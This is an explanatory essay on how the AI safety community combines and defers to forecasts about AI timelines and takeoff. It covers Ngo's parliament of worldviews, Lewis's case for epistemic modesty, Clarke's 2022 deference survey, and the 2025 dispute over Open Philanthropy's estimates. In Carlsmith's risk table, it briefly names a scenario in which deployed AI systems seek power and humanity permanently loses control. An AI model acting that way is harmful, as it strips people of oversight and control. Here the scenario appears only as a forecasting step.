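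His main example was a student deciding whether to apply to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Under worldview A, she is very likely to get in and very likely to regret going. Under worldview B, she will almost certainly be rejected but would be happy there. Suppose the chance of admission is 90% and the value of attending is −10 under A, while they are 10% and +10 under B. Averaging the chances gives 50% and averaging the values gives 0, so applying looks neutral. But the expected value of applying is −9 under A and +1 under B, which average to −4.

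The two answers differ because A is optimistic about admission and pessimistic about attending, and B is the reverse. Averaging each number separately hides that pattern. In general,

$$\text{average of } pv = (\text{average } p)(\text{average } v) + \text{cov}(p, v)$$

where *p* is the chance of admission, *v* is the value of attending, and the covariance is −4 in this case.

The error can also make the average more optimistic than either worldview, as Ngo said. If A's value is −2 instead of −10, averaging each number separately gives 0.5 × 4 = 2, while A's expected value is −1.8 and B's is still 1. If applying takes time and trouble equivalent to 1.5, it isn't worthwhile under either worldview, but it looks worthwhile when the averaged numbers are used.

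Ngo acknowledged that a careful person would avoid this mistake by averaging only the final expected values. But he thought most people who averaged views didn't do this, and that expected values were hard to compare anyway. Someone who wants to change the culture and someone who wants technical research may have no common unit for their results. If one of them claims an enormous effect, as in Shah's example, that claim determines the average.

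He therefore imagined a parliament with a delegate for each worldview. Each delegate gets votes in proportion to how useful their advice seems likely to be, and uses them on the decisions they care about most. A delegate for Yudkowsky's worldview might decide part of the curriculum for promising new researchers, for example, and leave most of the pandemic budget alone.

In this system, accuracy matters less than usefulness. Someone might correctly predict that computing power would drive AI progress but also believe that nobody can influence the future, and a funder who adopted that worldview would see nothing worth doing.

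Shah restated the idea as choosing a panel of people, giving each a weight, and dividing money and time in proportion. He found this reasonable but thought the weights still mattered a lot, because raising a worldview's share from 10% to 20% would double its resources and send twice as many newcomers to MIRI's training programmes. Ngo answered that extra money would make little difference to alignment research, since nobody knew how to spend it well. He preferred researchers to act on their own strong views.

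Shah and Ngo both thought the best guide would be how well a person's past advice had worked, but they disagreed about how easy that was to judge. Shah scored it seven out of ten as a guide to future impact and one for ease of use. He gave a person's stated beliefs three and five on the same scales. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was an easy case, because Yudkowsky had persuaded people to start technical alignment work much earlier. Shah agreed that Yudkowsky's impact was probably good, but he had heard machine learning researchers dismiss AI risk as "crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". He also wondered how many people would have worked on alignment anyway, and how many had chosen the wrong problems because of Yudkowsky's forceful style.

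Agreement should also count differently on a panel of worldviews than on a panel of people. One commenter thought readers were overlooking Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who had entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and reached similar conclusions. Another replied that someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky was unlikely to become director of MIRI. Including Soares might double the weight of their shared view on a panel of people, but on a panel of worldviews his agreement would add weight only to the extent that it made the view more credible.

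### Objections to Ngo's proposal

One of the four difficulties Ngo himself raised is that advice is harder to combine than probabilities, since there is no halfway point between turning left and turning right. He replied that real decisions usually offer more than two options, and that a decision-maker can divide a budget among worldviews, spending each share on what matters most under that worldview.

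Advice is also harder to score, because people follow only a little of the advice they get and never learn how the rest would have turned out. In practice, Ngo expected people to keep using predictions as a stand-in. But he would credit a prediction more for being new and roughly right than for having a precise probability, which is another form of his disagreement with Garfinkel.

Ngo also noticed that his parliament had no way to give a worldview more influence over the people it could help most. He suggested imagining that the delegates had traded influence before learning which world they would live in, but he left the details open. He also worried that he had replaced one hard problem with a harder one. To negotiate well, delegates have to understand one another's worldviews, and people were using the method because they couldn't do that. Delegates might also threaten each other. He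 still defended the method for simple negotiations in good faith, which people already find intuitive.

One critic thought he was going in "totally the wrong direction", arguing that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so people can usually use several without conflict. Yudkowsky might have no firm prediction about any single feature of future AI, but be sure that the features needed for easy alignment won't occur together. A second researcher might have a rule that has solved many other problems and expect it to solve alignment too. Both rules may have worked well elsewhere, but at least one must fail here. The critic would keep both and study where each fails, because negotiating between them would leave the reasons behind them unexamined.

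Ngo replied that he was also against forcing a resolution, and that his method was for people who have to act before they can do that work. The critic accepted that they might agree. The difference still matters for takeoff, because a newcomer with a free evening needs something like Ngo's method, but researchers who use it for years will know what Yudkowsky recommends without finding out whether he is right.

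### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) offers a stricter rule than Garfinkel's. Lewis argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally good judge. If experts are much better placed to judge, he thinks people should adopt the experts' view, which he compares to ignoring a sundial when an atomic clock is available.

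Lewis's basic case is a disagreement about whether a tree is an oak. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges and have discussed all the evidence, but Adam still puts the probability at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and Lewis thinks they both should too. If Adam stays closer to 80% because he finds the shape of the leaves convincing, he counts that evidence twice, since he already used it to reach 80%.

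Lewis extends averaging to people who know only each other's probabilities, which goes too far if they have seen different evidence. Suppose Adam and Beatrice started at even odds and then looked at separate parts of the tree. Adam's evidence gives odds of 4 to 1 for an oak, and Beatrice's gives odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying these gives 8 to 3, or about 73%. Most people with views on takeoff have read the same papers, so averaging is closer to right there.

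Lewis describes people known for being right against the consensus as "epistemic venture capitalists". Their bold guesses beat chance but are still usually wrong. When one of them attacks a consensus, others should become less sure of it and look into the question, but not switch sides. Applied to Yudkowsky, Lewis's view matches Ngo's on whose ideas to investigate and Garfinkel's on whose probabilities to believe.

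Ngo thinks this rule would give the right answer nearly every time, but that someone who never believes extreme claims may miss the one or two that matter more than all the others. People following Lewis's rule would also almost never base an important decision on their own opinion. In the 2022 discussion Ngo wrote that modesty must be destroyed, although his 2017 blog post *Epistemic modesty* had made points very similar to Lewis's.

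Strong modesty also faces a problem when applied to itself. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject it, so a modest person should apparently give it up. Lewis asks for an exemption for the rule itself and admits that this is inelegant, but he points out that many other theories have the same kind of problem.

He takes the danger of double counting seriously, and like Aird, he wants people to publish their independent impressions. He thinks they should mostly keep their all-things-considered views private.

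The damage from double counting grows quickly as people defer more. Suppose a hundred equally good judges guess a cow's weight in turn, and each announces a mixture of the average guess so far and their own estimate. If the average so far makes up half of each mixture, the final average is about as accurate as 42 independent guesses. If it makes up 80%, the final average is about as accurate as five.

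Lewis also accepts that a community of purely modest people would never discover anything. He suggests that overconfident geniuses could explore new ideas while calmer people decide how much to believe. So he sees a role for a thinker like Yudkowsky, but doesn't think everyone else should adopt that thinker's probabilities.

His rule is hardest to apply when people disagree about who the experts are. He asks whom an outsider in the early 1940s should have believed about whether a vastly more powerful bomb was possible. Experts on explosives would have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Takeoff has the same problem, since economists, chip designers, machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers each know part of the subject. Choosing among them means deciding what takeoff mostly depends on, which is much of what Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing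 about.

### Applying the rules to takeoff

Suppose a donor has $10 million to spend. She can pay for safety methods designed to work the first time, which are most useful in a fast takeoff, or for experiments on weaker AI systems, which are most useful in a slow one. She asks four researchers how likely a fast takeoff is. Christiano says about one in three, the figure he gave Alexander. Two others say 20%, and Yudkowsky, for the sake of the example, says 90%. The donor's own impression is 20%.

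Suppose also that the first-time methods would do twice as much good per dollar in a fast takeoff as the experiments would in a slow one, and that each extra dollar is as useful as the last. She should then spend everything on the first-time methods if the chance of a fast takeoff is above one in three, and everything on the experiments if it is lower.

| Rule | Chance of fast takeoff | What she funds |
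|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel: the four researchers count equally | 41% | first-time methods |
| Lewis: she counts as a fifth equal judge | 37% | first-time methods |
| Ngo in June 2022: halve Yudkowsky's number, then give it 30% of the weight | 31% | experiments |
| Ngo in July 2022: give Yudkowsky's worldview 30% of the budget | none needed | $3 million on Yudkowsky's advice, $7 million on the others' |

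Ngo's June method gives Yudkowsky more weight than Garfinkel's does (30% rather than 25%), but it produces a lower chance of the fast takeoff Yudkowsky expects because it also halves his estimate. People who argue about how much to defer to him can therefore misjudge which side's method would leave them more worried.

Under Ngo's July method, Yudkowsky's $3 million might not go to either project. One participant in the discussion thought Yudkowsky's worldview would favour paying influential people millions of dollars to spend a week on the arguments, or trying to create computer copies of human brains before AGI arrives. The donor could also halve Yudkowsky's confidence without changing his share of the money. But she still has to choose that share, which Ngo set at 30% as an illustration. Neither he nor Lewis explains how to get from a record like Yudkowsky's to a particular number.

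Ngo's critic would tell her to spend some of the money finding out why the researchers disagree. She could, for example, pay someone to study how much a chip shortage would slow AI research once AI does most of it.

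## Who people said they deferred to in 2022

Garfinkel, Ngo and Lewis disagreed about how much weight to give a thinker like Yudkowsky, but none of them had data on whom the community trusted. In October 2022 Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran a short survey to find out. It covered timelines, not takeoff, and appears to be the only survey of its kind.

### A request to name sources

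Clarke advertised the survey in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. He wrote that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines, and that people had answers ready. He suspected that few had worked out a date themselves, and he seldom heard anyone explain where their date came from.

Clarke worried that people who kept hearing the same views would overestimate their evidence and change their minds too little when new evidence arrived. The community might come to believe it had largely settled the question. Groups of friends might converge on a date just because they talked to each other, although he added that it can be useful for different groups to work on different assumptions. People who never say how they defer also don't have to check whether they defer sensibly.

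He asked people without a view of their own to name their source whenever they gave a date, and to ask others for their sources. He suggested that someone could say they had put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, but hadn't read enough of her report to know whether they accepted its assumptions. Others could say that they followed Cotra because she seemed to have thought about the question most, or that they didn't know whom to follow.

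One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI would very soon reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter questioned a couple of them further and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but anyone who had treated these as a dozen independent judgements would have been much too confident. The commenter had also been asking people about their sources over the past year and often got no answer.

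### What 91 people answered

Survey respondents were asked who they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. They could name themselves to indicate that they relied on their own "inside view", or independent impression. The survey was open to anyone, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong took part.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported that respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often, or more, as any answer below them. Other answers included Metaculus and surveys of AI experts.

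Given these ratios, at most 45 of the 91 respondents can have named Yudkowsky, even if all 91 named Cotra, so more than half left him out of their top three. Only four months earlier, Garfinkel had warned the community against deferring to him too much. But Yudkowsky had declined to give a median year for AGI, which made him an awkward source for a date. People may have relied on him more for other questions.

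Clarke also calculated a weighted score, giving a source three points each time someone ranked it first, two for second and one for third. The order changed a little but the overall pattern stayed the same, so Cotra's lead doesn't seem to have come from people ranking her low. The points are still a crude measure of trust, because someone who relies almost entirely on Cotra gives her the same three points as someone who ranks her just ahead of two others.

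Clarke had expected fewer people to name themselves and less variety among the other names. He had also expected Metaculus and the expert surveys to rank higher, but he was glad they hadn't. Many of the experts seemed to have given inconsistent answers, and he saw little reason to expect AI researchers to be good at forecasting AGI, since it isn't their job.

### Five names, fewer sources

Apart from themselves, respondents most often named Cotra, Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Clarke thought some of these five held highly correlated views, which are weaker evidence than independent ones, so he also grouped the answers. McCaffary's notes to the survey's code, *AI timelines deference*, list co-writing a report and repeatedly expressing similar views in public as signs of such a correlation.

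| Group | Answers included | Most mentions one respondent could add |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano, the biological anchors report | 3 |
| MIRI | Yudkowsky, MIRI | 2 |
| Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo | 1 |
| Inside view | the respondent | 1 |
| Everyone else | all other answers | 3 |

The five names reduce to three sources when grouped, and even that probably overstates the variety. Cotra's report had influenced Kokotajlo's and Karnofsky's forecast dates, and Christiano had helped her with it. Of the five, only Yudkowsky rejected her method outright.

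The people who used Cotra's method had median dates ranging from about 2030 for Kokotajlo to about 2060 for Karnofsky, so their followers would have planned for very different futures. But any basic flaw in the method would have affected all their forecasts.

The group totals are also easy to misread because they count mentions, not people. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano added three to the Open Philanthropy total, but could add only one to Kokotajlo's, however much they deferred to him. Sixty mentions of the Open Philanthropy group could have come from sixty people or from twenty.

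### Epoch AI's ranking

A commenter on the results pointed out that Epoch AI's staff had ranked their sources quite differently. In a January 2023 review of timeline forecasts, eight staff members judged how likely each of five sources was to be well calibrated. On average they gave 40% of the weight to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters chosen for strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Metaculus got 23%, Cotra 17%, Karnofsky 12% and a survey of 738 machine learning researchers 8%. Five of the eight ranked Samotsvety first, two ranked Cotra first and one ranked Metaculus first.

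Epoch AI chose the five candidates, so its ranking can't show how its staff would have rated Yudkowsky, Christiano or Kokotajlo. Epoch left out Kokotajlo's forecast because he had explained it in less detail. Still, people who studied AI trends for a living preferred forecasters with scored predictions, while the forum users mostly passed over such forecasters.

The choice made little difference to the date, though. Metaculus had a median of 2039, Cotra 2040 and Samotsvety 2043. Cotra also still influenced Epoch AI's staff. In a separate rating of forecasting models, they gave her biological anchors model half the weight. Those who trusted her model most also tended to trust her personal forecast more.

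Samotsvety's forecast may have been partly based on the same kind of reasoning. The team had recently moved its date much earlier, and Epoch AI attributed much of the change to a shift from broad historical comparisons to models that, like Cotra's, use detailed trends in computing and algorithms.

### How far to trust the answers

The survey did not define how much someone had to think about a borrowed view before it counted as their own. Someone who had spent half an hour with Cotra's spreadsheet could honestly have named themselves, Cotra or her report. In the discussion under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke said the concept of deference was even less clear in the community than he had thought.

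People also meant different things by deferring, even when they would have written the same name on the form. Aaron Mai, another commenter, distinguished adopting someone's probability from treating it as evidence, and the two can move a person in opposite directions. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by 2050 and learns that Cotra puts it at 60%. If they adopt her number, they drop to 60%. If they treat it as independent evidence, they multiply their odds of 9 to 1 by hers of 3 to 2 and get 13.5 to 1, or about 93%.

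Mai suggested a better test: ask people for a probability, show them someone else's, and then ask again. Researchers could compare how far people moved with how far they should move under the multiplication rule. Because the rule assumes separate evidence, Mai proposed using the test on claims that were new to the respondent. Nobody seems to have run this test on AI forecasts.

The number of people who named themselves is probably too high. Clarke suspected that people with inside views were more eager to respond because having one is "cool". A commenter added that people may not want to admit, even to themselves, that they lack an inside view, and proposed retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?"

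One respondent later came close to confirming this. They couldn't remember whether they had put "inside view" on the form, but thought it likely, and believed they had been too eager to claim one. They actually had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up largely by spending time with a particular group. They realised that Cotra's date of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's estimate of five to seven years had influenced them. They would have given these forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. This is one person's account, but the mistake it describes would be hard to notice while filling in a form.

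The advertisement may also have raised Cotra's count. Clarke told readers that the survey would take thirty seconds. Two of his three examples of good wording mentioned Cotra or her model, and he thanked Kokotajlo for suggesting the survey, so anyone without a firm answer had just seen two names. This seems unlikely to explain all of Cotra's lead over Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, who were well known on these forums.

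Second-hand deference could have made people's sources look more varied than they were. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to someone in the main groups. If the dozen people from 2018 had answered a similar survey, they might have named a dozen different friends, and Hassabis might not have appeared. Clarke's main chart would also have left out most of those friends, because it excludes anyone named by only one respondent.

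Around the start of 2025, Cotra, the most popular source, wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. She thought they understood the important arguments as deeply as she did and had far more experience using the latest AI systems. She named her sources and explained why she trusted them, which is what Clarke had asked for. But anyone who still deferred to Cotra and had missed that comment was now indirectly deferring to engineers they might never have heard of.

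The survey also did not measure the influence of sources people distrust. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller described "anti-deference", in which people become more confident that AGI is coming soon after hearing a critic, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, say that today's methods cannot produce it.

Finally, the respondents were self-selected. People who answer a post about deference have probably thought about the subject more than most, and Clarke warned that they were unlikely to represent even the forums' users. Even a random sample of 91 would have had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way for shares near 50%.

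### From timelines to takeoff

The ranking can't be applied to views on takeoff. Cotra was well ahead on timelines because she had written the standard report on them, but that report did not forecast takeoff speed. Davidson's takeoff report came out in 2023, after the survey had closed. Yudkowsky and Christiano were the best-known opponents in the debate over takeoff, so a respondent who deferred to Cotra on timelines could easily have deferred to one of them on takeoff.

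People probably relied on others at least as much for takeoff as for timelines, since in October 2022 there was no widely used model of takeoff for them to experiment with. The respondent who mistook a group's opinions for an inside view could have made the same mistake about takeoff. But these are guesses, and the survey doesn't report how many people deferred on takeoff or to whom.

No later survey seems to have repeated Clarke's question for either subject. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on the backgrounds, personalities and opinions of about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the disagreement by testing how familiar AI experts were with ideas from AI safety. Their familiarity may help explain what they believe, but it doesn't show whose judgement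 they trust.

The interview study *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is more directly about deference. It includes "not enough independent thought" in what appears to be a list of the AI safety movement's mistakes. This is a complaint about deference and doesn't measure how common it is. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

In February 2026, organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders and prominent thinkers asked them about risks, dates and spending priorities. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. To learn how many of them had worked out a date for themselves, someone would have to ask them Clarke's question.

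## The dispute over what the funder's reports did

Respondents to Clarke's 2022 survey most often named Cotra as the forecaster they deferred to. Three years later, Yudkowsky argued that the estimates she and her colleagues published had done real damage, and he invited people to prove him wrong.

Yudkowsky (2025) posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the EA Forum and LessWrong on 20 December. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, especially those at Oxford, had badly misjudged when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. He believed that these estimates had controlled funding, and that the people who held them had promoted them at the expense of ones he considered saner. He had been telling people this in private and felt guilty that nobody had had a chance to refute it.

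He claimed that the estimates were wrong, that people deferred to them, and that the deference changed where money went. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people can ignore a mistaken report, and a funder can trust one and still make the grants it would have made without it.

Yudkowsky asked for examples of people with real power over large sums who expected AGI in under 30 years or put the risk of ruin above 10%. Failing that, he wanted evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Dissenters who had only written forum posts or been invited to parties didn't count. When Ben West asked on the EA Forum what period he meant, Yudkowsky said he would count only opinions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He thought ChatGPT had changed which opinions drew contemptuous looks, and that Open Philanthropy's opinions had depended on those looks.

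He also ruled out statements such as Karnofsky's, that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared them to a scene on a sinking steamship, where one passenger is shouting for everybody to get to the lifeboats and a man in an expensive suit stands up to announce a 10% chance that the ship will sink within the week.

### Two exhibits

Yudkowsky's example of a bad timeline was Cotra's median of about 30 years. His example of a bad risk estimate was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

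| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

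These multiply to about 5%. Yudkowsky called the calculation a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". He uses the term for splitting an event into many steps, giving each a cautious-sounding probability, and ending up with a tiny product. People tend to set the later probabilities too low because they don't fully imagine a world where all the earlier steps have happened. They also forget routes to disaster that skip a step.

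The multiplication is valid, but its result is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Six steps at 61% each give 5%, six at 68% give 10%, and six at 90% give 53%. A reader who thinks Carlsmith's probabilities are all slightly too low should therefore arrive at a much higher total. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Cotra moved her median to 2040 the same year, so the revised estimates for both of Yudkowsky's examples had crossed his thresholds of 30 years and 10% some months before ChatGPT. One participant on LessWrong asked whether an organisation whose researchers correct themselves that much within two years can be hopelessly broken. That's a fair question about the researchers, but their corrections don't show whether grants changed too, or whether readers who had adopted 2050 and 5% ever heard about the new estimates.

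### How much the replies conceded

Nobody seriously denied that Open Philanthropy had leaned towards the views Yudkowsky described. On LessWrong, the fullest reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* came from a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded. The researcher agreed that if one had to give the organisation a single set of beliefs for around 2020, it would be a median of about 30 years and a risk of about 10%. On the EA Forum, Cotton-Barratt thought Yudkowsky overstated the difference between his beliefs and Open Philanthropy's but was right about its direction.

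The former CHAI researcher added that a single set of beliefs leaves out a great deal, since the funder's reports disagreed with one another. Before his takeoff report, Davidson had written one on what he called semi-informative priors, which ignored nearly everything about how AI works. He treated each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as a trial that could have produced AGI and didn't. If the chance in the first year was 1 in *k*, then after *n* failures the chance in the next year is

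$$\frac{1}{k+n}$$

With *k* = 300 and the 65 failures up to 2020, the chance of success by the end of 2036 is about 4%. Davidson also counted trials by growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, and his central estimate was 8%. Cotra's model gave 18% for the same period, according to a comparison in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Davidson's 2023 takeoff report gave earlier dates than Cotra's. Readers who took 2050 as the funder's position were relying on one of three reports.

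The former CHAI researcher also denied that Open Philanthropy had set out to promote any of these numbers, and thought it published the reports to improve public discussion. Cotton-Barratt remembered them as honest attempts to work something out in public, though he granted that their coming from a big funder complicated matters. Both were probably right about the motive, but the effect was less neutral because Karnofsky had singled out Cotra's forecast for lay readers. Yudkowsky accepted that everyone had been earnest, but thought they had failed to see how hard it is to form beliefs about AI that aren't influenced by what pleases one's funders and friends.

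Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford held up worst. He had named William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, as typical of the Oxford group. MacAskill replied that his own timelines had been wrong but that nobody should treat him as representative of the others. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, then shared forecasts he had collected in 2017, when he asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, though not Bostrom, to draw curves showing their probability of AGI by each year. The median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Nobody saw anyone else's curve while drawing, which is the precaution that follows from Banerjee's model, although colleagues at one small institute had surely discussed the subject before.

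Six of those eight people expected AGI by 2035, fifteen years before Cotra's median. Yudkowsky was closer to being right about risk, since Ord's published estimate for AI was 10%. The exercise was private, so an outsider in 2020 could defer to Cotra's 2050 but not to the institute's 2034. One participant did find a public date earlier than Cotra's, in a 2017 report for Finland's foreign ministry that the institute had helped produce. The report cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

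### Whether the estimates were wrong

Titotal objected that we can't call estimates of AGI or ruin bad when neither has happened. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI, pointed out that Cotra counted AI as "transformative" only if it could raise the growth of the world economy tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. His own median estimate for such AI was still around 2045, so he didn't think events had refuted her.

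Most people in the discussion nevertheless thought the 2050 estimate was too late, including Karnofsky, who now sees a more than 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2031. The former CHAI researcher attributed the error to the model's not counting AI's help with building better AI, and noted that Open Philanthropy had itself pointed this out through Davidson. In a 2026 reassessment, Alexander attributed more of the error to the model's treatment of algorithms.

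It's harder to say that Yudkowsky did better. One participant tried to put his views and Cotra's on the same scale by asking when an AI could kill everyone and run the economy without people. They guessed that Cotra's 2020 views implied about 2056. For Yudkowsky, they used his 2017 even-odds bet with Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and a December 2022 tweet in which he guessed that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Read generously, the tweet implies 2028.

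The participant thought Yudkowsky would look better if such an AI came before 2037 and Cotra if it came later. On a calendar, the midpoint between their dates is in the early 2040s, but 2037 makes sense if errors are measured as ratios. Counted from the end of 2022, Yudkowsky's wait was about 6 years and Cotra's about 33, and the wait that misses both by the same factor is

$$\sqrt{6 \times 33} \approx 14 \text{ years}$$

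The participant gave a 55% chance that such an AI would arrive by 2037, which put Yudkowsky only slightly ahead. The acceleration that METR found in October 2026 should widen his lead. But this is a poor comparison, because both of Yudkowsky's predictions were half jokes. Somebody had to reconstruct his curve from a bet and a tweet, while Cotra published a whole curve that anyone could check.

Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things, and that he had called Cotra's dates too late only because people insist on being told the direction of an error. His critic replied that Yudkowsky was treating people who expected AGI in 2050 as fools. This would be very unfair if AGI came after 2037, the critic argued, so Yudkowsky must be confident that it wouldn't. Cotra had also resisted forecasts that could turn out far too early. The critic expected *AI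 2027* to turn out that way, and thought Cotra deserved some credit if such forecasts did.

The risk estimates can't be scored in the same way. If AI far surpasses human level and nothing terrible happens, someone who put the risk at 10% would outscore someone who said 50% by only log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the worst happens, no one will be alive to compare the estimates. The former CHAI researcher thought 10% still looked fine because so little evidence had come in, but for the same reason it can't yet count as a success.

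### Who was deferring to whom

The former CHAI researcher largely agreed with Yudkowsky about deference. The researcher thought some communities had deferred to Open Philanthropy a lot, though probably more because its staff had a reputation as good thinkers than because they had money. The researcher also thought that the rationalist community around LessWrong had deferred to Yudkowsky for much the same reason, and that both groups underestimate how much they defer.

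In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said he had disliked the title *AI 2027* because it gave up credibility in 2027 for immediate attention, but he hadn't complained because he didn't expect it to have any effect. Kokotajlo was surprised. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky early on, and was "fairly confident" in hindsight that it would have picked another title if he had objected. Yudkowsky noted that he might have underestimated his influence on people who forecast AI for a living.

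Staff at Open Philanthropy also worried about deference. One of them refused to give the former CHAI researcher an opinion on some question, so that grantees wouldn't fit their work to the funder's views. The researcher found this frustrating, and argued that the group was far too opinionated to adopt anyone's beliefs without examining them. If staff often kept quiet like this, grantees had less to defer to in private, but the published reports became almost the only guide to what the funder thought.

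Those reports may also have given a skewed picture of what people around Open Philanthropy believed. Another participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom the organisation treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked everyone to keep this secret, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. MacAskill, too, remembered that close advisers had expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, and that people around the organisation generally expected it sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

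If these memories are right, outsiders who deferred to Open Philanthropy's published dates got later dates than its advisers believed. This is a worse problem than double counting, since a reader who allowed for every shared source would still have been misled. Someone suggested publishing a hash of a secret belief as a partial remedy. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it reveals nothing useful about the text. The writer can release the text years later, and anyone can check that it produces the same code.

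Carlsmith's estimate seems to have had less authority than Cotra's. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that both reports represented the funder's view. But Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought Carlsmith's paper was silly at the time, and believed that most people working on the funder's AI risk grants put the risk higher than Carlsmith did. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also doubted that the report had much influence inside the organisation. The commenter had little respect for estimates as low as 10%, and so had no reason to play down the report's influence.

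People could also reach such numbers without Carlsmith's report. In August 2019, two years before it, Rohin Shah told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, that there was very roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those worried about the long-term future. He gave this figure before taking other researchers' opinions into account, so it was an independent impression in Aird's sense. But Shah was then a doctoral student at CHAI, which Open Philanthropy helped fund.

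Participants also argued about whether trusting Cotra's report had been reasonable. Its defenders admitted that the argument was a little crazy but called it the best available. A critic answered that weak arguments exist for every possible date, so finding one for 2050 is hardly any evidence that AGI will arrive then, since we would expect to find one either way. This reasoning applies Goldman's test for experts to an argument. The former CHAI researcher replied that Cotra's framework was thinly supported but had a middling chance of being a good way to think about the subject, which is enough to move someone who starts with almost no opinion. Adopting her whole curve, though, would usually have been a mistake.

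### Whether the money moved

Yudkowsky's most serious claim has the least evidence behind it, although Open Philanthropy's staff certainly had the power he attributed to them. A commenter under *lukeprog's quick takes* recalls that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, almost never rejected a grant they recommended. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that the organisation deliberately gave great weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers, so a report's median mattered only as far as those individuals acted on it.

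Shlegeris said they mostly hadn't. He thought most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios where AI arrived in less than 30 years and the risk was above 10%. Many staff held such views, and many also thought money could do the most in those scenarios. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that he would not have given AI such high priority unless it had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

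A funder can expect AGI late and still pay mainly for work that assumes it is early. Let *p* be the chance that AGI comes early, and suppose a grant does *E* units of good in that case, while a rival grant does *L* units if AGI comes late. The funder should choose the first if

$$\frac{E}{L} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At *p* = 15%, the early grant has to be 5.7 times as valuable as its rival to be the better choice, and at 50% it only has to be slightly more valuable. If it is ten times as valuable, both funders choose it, so Cotra's date doesn't affect the decision. If it is only three times as valuable, a funder who trusts a late date makes the wrong grant. Shlegeris and the former CHAI researcher thought the date didn't affect the choice for most technical research, because researchers nearly always want to work on the urgent case anyway.

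Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, made a similar defence. A 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed to him more than enough to justify urgent action, and he had spent a lot of time asking what the organisation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He compared himself to a trader, who can decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge without a full forecast of its price. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, since many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some wanted him to give out money as fast as possible.

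Yudkowsky did not change his mind. He thought that when a funder tells researchers that disaster is probably distant and survivable, but pays them to write papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. When asked how this happens, he said it was some mixture of who gets funded and researchers knowing what their funder likes to hear. He had no estimate of how much each contributed. As an example, he said that a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, had been paid for their views and had given only a 1% chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025.

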